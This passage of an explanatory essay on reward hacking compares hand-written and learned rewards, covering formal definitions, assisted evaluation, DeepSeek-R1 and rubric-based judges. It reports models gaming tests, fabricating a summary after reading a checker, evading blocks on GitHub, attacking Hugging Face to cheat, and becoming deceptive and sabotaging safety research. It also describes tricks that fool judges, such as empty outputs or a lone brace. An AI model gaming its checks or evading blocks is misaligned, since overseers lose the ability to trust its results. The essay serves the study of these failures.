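The researchers then trained the judge further on examples of correct and incorrect answers. On the rejected answers, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68 to 73 percent, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49 to 62 percent. The policy trained against this more accurate judge learned to exploit it, and the policy's best benchmark score was only 55.6. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the judge's reward began to diverge from the true reward, as measured by GPT-4o, near step 450. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but its verdicts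 had agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples.

The programs mostly erred by withholding reward from good answers, which slows and limits learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit. The exploited judge instead rewarded bad answers. In another experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88 percent of the judge's false positives were empty outputs.

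This is the best evidence that hand-written rewards can be harder to exploit, but it comes from a task that suits them. Short mathematical answers have a known correct value, so a program only has to compare two expressions. Boat racing and backflips have no answer key. Learned rewards also varied in how easily they could be exploited. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easily fooled by patterns such as empty characters or garbled text, while judges that give only a verdict were much more robust. Training against a verdict-only judge produced no reward hacking.

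Huang and colleagues' result also shows why repairs to learned rewards are hard to trust. After fine-tuning, the judge did better on the available test but was easier to exploit. Someone who adds a condition to a hand-written formula can work out which behaviours it affects, but further training changes a network's scores for many inputs at once, including inputs nobody has checked.

Some knowledge about hand-written rewards carries over from one task to another. The rule for when rewards for progress leave the best policy unchanged holds in any environment, so a designer who learned it from the boat-racing example can use it for a robot arm. With learned rewards, finding an exploit, labelling it and retraining works on many tasks, but each new reward model needs its own corrections.

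The effects of a bad learned reward can spread beyond the reward model. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins in early 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then used some of those models' outputs to train new ones. Correcting the reward model would no longer have been enough, because the training data also contained the goblin mentions. The same could happen with a hand-written reward if developers trained new models on the outputs it had encouraged.

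### Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward

Anecdotes and experiments leave open whether any imperfect reward could be completely safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) answered this question mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*). They call the reward used in training the proxy, whether it is hand-written or learned.

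Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ the average it earns under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

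Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. This pair of rewards is hackable because switching from those two rooms to the attic raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms that earns more proxy reward is worth less to the owner.

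Even this proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the bedroom nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first policy now earns more by the proxy and is worth less to the owner.

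Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study, which have finitely many states and actions. If the true reward isn't constant and the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value, which teaches the agent nothing. The result still holds if only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, other unhackable proxies exist, like the one for the attic and bedroom.

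The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. A small change in the policy changes these frequencies slightly. Each reward function makes some changes profitable and others costly. Unless two reward functions agree about all of them, some change gains under one and loses under the other. When random policies are available, the agent can make a small change in any direction, so it can make that one.

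The proof applies however the proxy was made, because a game score, a formula and a network fitted to 5,000 human comparisons are all reward functions. To be unhackable, a learned reward would have to rank every possible policy correctly, including policies whose behaviour no evaluator has seen. Human feedback may bring a reward closer to what people want, but a proxy that misorders just two absurd policies still counts as hackable, as the boat's score does. The result therefore can't show which kind of reward is safer in practice.

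Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using reward learning to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. On this view, a learned reward is an aid to training rather than a specification of what people want. McKinney and colleagues hold a similar view. The theorem supports the same advice for hand-written rewards, since nearly all of those are hackable too.

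The claim that a reward "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including cases where an agent misses a very good outcome. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, but a dishwashing reward that ignores that possibility is hackable under this definition. They also say that, with some care, people have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

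Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models in nine Atari games, and the agents did much worse in three. These counts are not directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards specifically to study misspecification, and Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models that they would normally have kept updating. Both results still show that a hackable reward can be optimised without an obvious disaster.

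### A definition with a threshold

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to how people use the term. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before training on feedback. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy $\tilde\pi$ that is worse than the base policy $\pi_0$ by the true reward:

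$$J_1(\tilde\pi) < J_1(\pi_0)$$

Requiring correlation excludes rewards that no sensible designer would choose. If designers trained an agent to maximise the negative of what they want, the result would be terrible, but it would be odd to say the agent had hacked their reward.

The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards. Someone writing a reward for self-driving cars might choose average speed, because higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. A reward model becomes a reasonable proxy by fitting human judgements of the base policy's behaviour. In both cases, the proxy's correlation with the true goal may disappear once the agent behaves differently. Laidlaw and colleagues observed this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback. In all four, penalising departures from the base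 policy's behaviour prevented the hacking and still allowed some improvement. This is good evidence that hand-written and learned rewards fail through the same mechanism, and that at least one remedy works for both.

A less demanding definition also makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version of it to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, optimising a repaired reward can't make the agent perform worse than a reference policy. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the repaired reward would probably still count as hackable.

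However, the threshold excludes some behaviour that most people would call an exploit. After training, Luo and colleagues' simulated robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. If the true reward counts only correct drawers, the robot improved on its starting policy, so this was not reward hacking. It counts as reward hacking only if the true reward includes a large enough penalty for opening the wrong drawer, and someone has to decide how large that penalty is.

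## What researchers now use in place of a single learned reward

Besides writing a reward formula by hand or training a network on unaided human judgements, developers can give the evaluators AI assistants, have a program check answers where possible, or have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. They may combine several of these methods to train a single model. Agents have found exploits in the automated methods as well.

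### Assistants for the evaluator

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme that kept the learned reward but gave human evaluators more help. It addressed tasks that people can't judge unaided because the result is too technical or too large, or takes too long to show its effects. In its proposed method, recursive reward modeling, agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones.

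One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to give a single judgement, so one round would run like this:

1. People train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising a plot, checking grammar or describing how the characters develop. The assistants learn by ordinary reward modeling.
2. The novel-writing agent produces drafts.
3. The assistants report on the drafts, and a person uses the reports to judge them.
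4. A reward model learns from those judgements, and the novel-writing agent trains against it.

In the next round, the newly trained agent helps people judge a still harder task. The plan assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. The paper supports this with problems such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick.

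The paper also uses logic to describe what an assistant adds. An unaided person can check claims of the form $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, where the agent offers a result $x$ and the person tests whether it has the property $\varphi$. With an assistant, the claim can take the form $\exists x\,\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$. For example, $x$ might be a program that should give the right output for every input $y$. Nobody can try every input, but an assistant trained to find failures can offer its best candidate for an input that breaks the program, and the person has to check only that one.

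This works only if the assistant finds the failures. With the simulated robot hand, an assistant that reported the distance between the fingers and the ball would have served the same purpose as the white lines. But if people had trained that assistant using the same misleading video, it could have learned to confirm the false grasp. The paper leaves open whether such mistakes grow from round to round or the process can correct them. It also warns that the assistants must cover every aspect of the task, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

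### What tests of assisted evaluation have found

Google DeepMind tested AI assistance with fact-checking, a job that human raters already do. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A fact-checking model with web search labelled 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of the raters. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters did better, labelling 71.3 percent correctly compared with the model's 60.5 percent. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

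The researchers then tried nine forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly helped was showing raters the search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the model was right but worse when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it.

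Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple ways to help people judge a model's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 percent of them correctly. Some first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy only on questions GPT-4 got wrong. In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, some with its guidance on how to check its claims. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, with or without this guidance.

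Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants had probably known facts that the model lacked. If so, the result only weakly supports recursive reward modeling, which needs people to judge well on subjects where the agent knows more than they do.

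Other tests use a weaker language model in place of the person. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, judgements were better with a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer than when the judge saw only the stronger model's defence of it. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

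In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. The format may also need to suit the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. This helped the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse than with debate.

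These results show that assistance can improve judgements, mostly by modest amounts and under conditions that designers have to check. They are weaker evidence about exploits, because Jain, Recchia, Elasky and their colleagues measured how well assisted evaluators judged a set of answers but did not train a policy against those judgements. Good accuracy doesn't rule out exploits, since Robometer also did well on an accuracy test but rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

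### Why DeepSeek left learned rewards out of reasoning training

For reasoning tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek went back to rewards that a program computes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company had found neural reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process.

The company's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, earned two rewards with equal weight. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code on prepared tests. The format reward required the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, called GRPO, compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

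$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This training used no human judgements and no worked examples of reasoning.

Checkable rewards suit mathematics problems with a definite result, programming problems with tests, and logic puzzles. Even on these tasks, they usually depend only on the result. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can earn the same reward for a correct guess with invented reasoning as for a sound derivation.

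### Passing the tests without doing the task

A set of tests is also a hand-written reward, so it can be as misleading as the score in CoastRunners. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong output. A model had three attempts, saw which outputs the tests expected, and could decline to submit anything. To pass every test, it had to write code that gave the wrong output.

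In another of their eight settings, the models had to complete a set of tasks, including summarizing an article, but the article's file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, found that it tested only the format, and made up a summary. This is harder to excuse than a programmer doing what the tests demand. Every leading model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings.

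The researchers also compared four openly available models with versions given further reinforcement learning on reasoning. The further training raised the rate of exploits by 32 to 170 percent, and by 56 percent between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others. This is consistent with models learning to exploit tests by training on ones they can game. But some of the models had also trained against reward models, and some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards.

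Telling a model not to reward hack has mixed results. In figures that METR published in 2025 and Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80 percent of attempts under the original instructions and in 70 percent when told not to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that instructions not to exploit a particular feature of the task worked much better in their settings, though they didn't end the behaviour. However, somebody has to know about the loophole already to write such an instruction.

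Closing a known loophole can also lead agents to look for another. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site where agents could find solutions, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

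### How a rubric becomes a number

Most medical advice and scientific explanation has no answer key. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. If the judge finds that the criterion holds, $g_k$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

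$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This invented rubric is for a question about frequent headaches:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| States the maximum daily dose of a painkiller | 3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends antibiotics | −2 | No | 2 |

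The answer earns 9 of 12 points, a reward of 0.75. If it includes "follow the dosing instructions" and the judge accepts this as stating the maximum dose, the reward rises to 1.

People can read and correct a rubric, but a neural network still applies it, so a policy can exploit the network's mistakes as well as gaps in the rubric.

### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) unanimously rejected.

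| Judge and subject | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all judgements | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Answers vary between checkpoints, so some wrong credits would appear by chance. The rise in wrong credits under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their level. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also point to exploitation. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

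The researchers classified more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit and found three kinds of mistake, which were about equally common. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as if it were stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

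A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, grader models using the rubric rated its answers above the original model's, while those judging overall quality without the rubric rated the original model's answers higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This was probably partly because all the weights in these datasets were positive. An answer could gain points for an extra paragraph that mentioned something on the list, but it lost no points for a false or irrelevant statement unless a criterion happened to cover it.

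### Empty answers that a judge accepts

Language-model judges also accept some text that doesn't resemble an answer. In experiments for the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted, which overwhelmed the judge so that it approved failures. Adding a check on the text's style stopped this. Judges of mathematics answers sometimes accept a single opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:".

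A judge may accept several such tricks, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, investigated which of them a policy exploits first. Their predictor, which they call exposure, is the number of times per training step that a trick earns a reward at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is how often the starting policy produces the trick, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and is accepted 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

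Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and each time the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. The same calculation helps explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited the more accurate judge. That judge accepted the opening brace on 63 percent of problems, while the less accurate model it was built from accepted it on 13 percent.

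All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the formula for $A_i$ may explain. In Lyu and colleagues' groups of eight answers, a trick that earns the only reward in its group has an $A_i$ of about 2.5. On an easy problem where six of the eight answers earn a reward, the same trick has an $A_i$ of only about 0.5. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare rewarded answer to a hard problem, whether it is a correct solution or an exploit.

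The 12 runs don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had taught it the tricks beforehand. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

### Whether learned rewards were a detour

R1-Zero is the best evidence that learned rewards were unnecessary for tasks with checkable answers. When a program can compare an answer with the known one, a network trained to predict human approval mainly adds another source of error.

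The argument doesn't extend far beyond those tasks. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, and its training had done little for writing or general questions. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought learned rewards back alongside the programs. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing the better answer in each pair, and a safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe.

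DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

The final stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 percent on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers. Its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The learned rewards seem to have taught R1 something that the programs could not. But DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the helpfulness comparisons, so the gain on that benchmark partly measures how well R1 learned to write answers that a similar judge would score highly.

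Programming is also harder to check than it looks, because tests can show that a program gives the right outputs but not that another programmer could maintain it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, its programs became harder to read. Rogero expects checking code, rather than writing it, to become the bottleneck as coding agents become too capable for the programs that verify their work. If so, more programming tasks will need the kind of judgement that learned rewards were meant to supply.

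Learned rewards may also be needed to correct harmful behaviour that models pick up from training on checkable rewards. Rogero describes research at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

DeepSeek says that a reliable reward is difficult to build by any method for tasks such as writing. Where it had no reliable reward, it had human annotators create examples for the model to imitate, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
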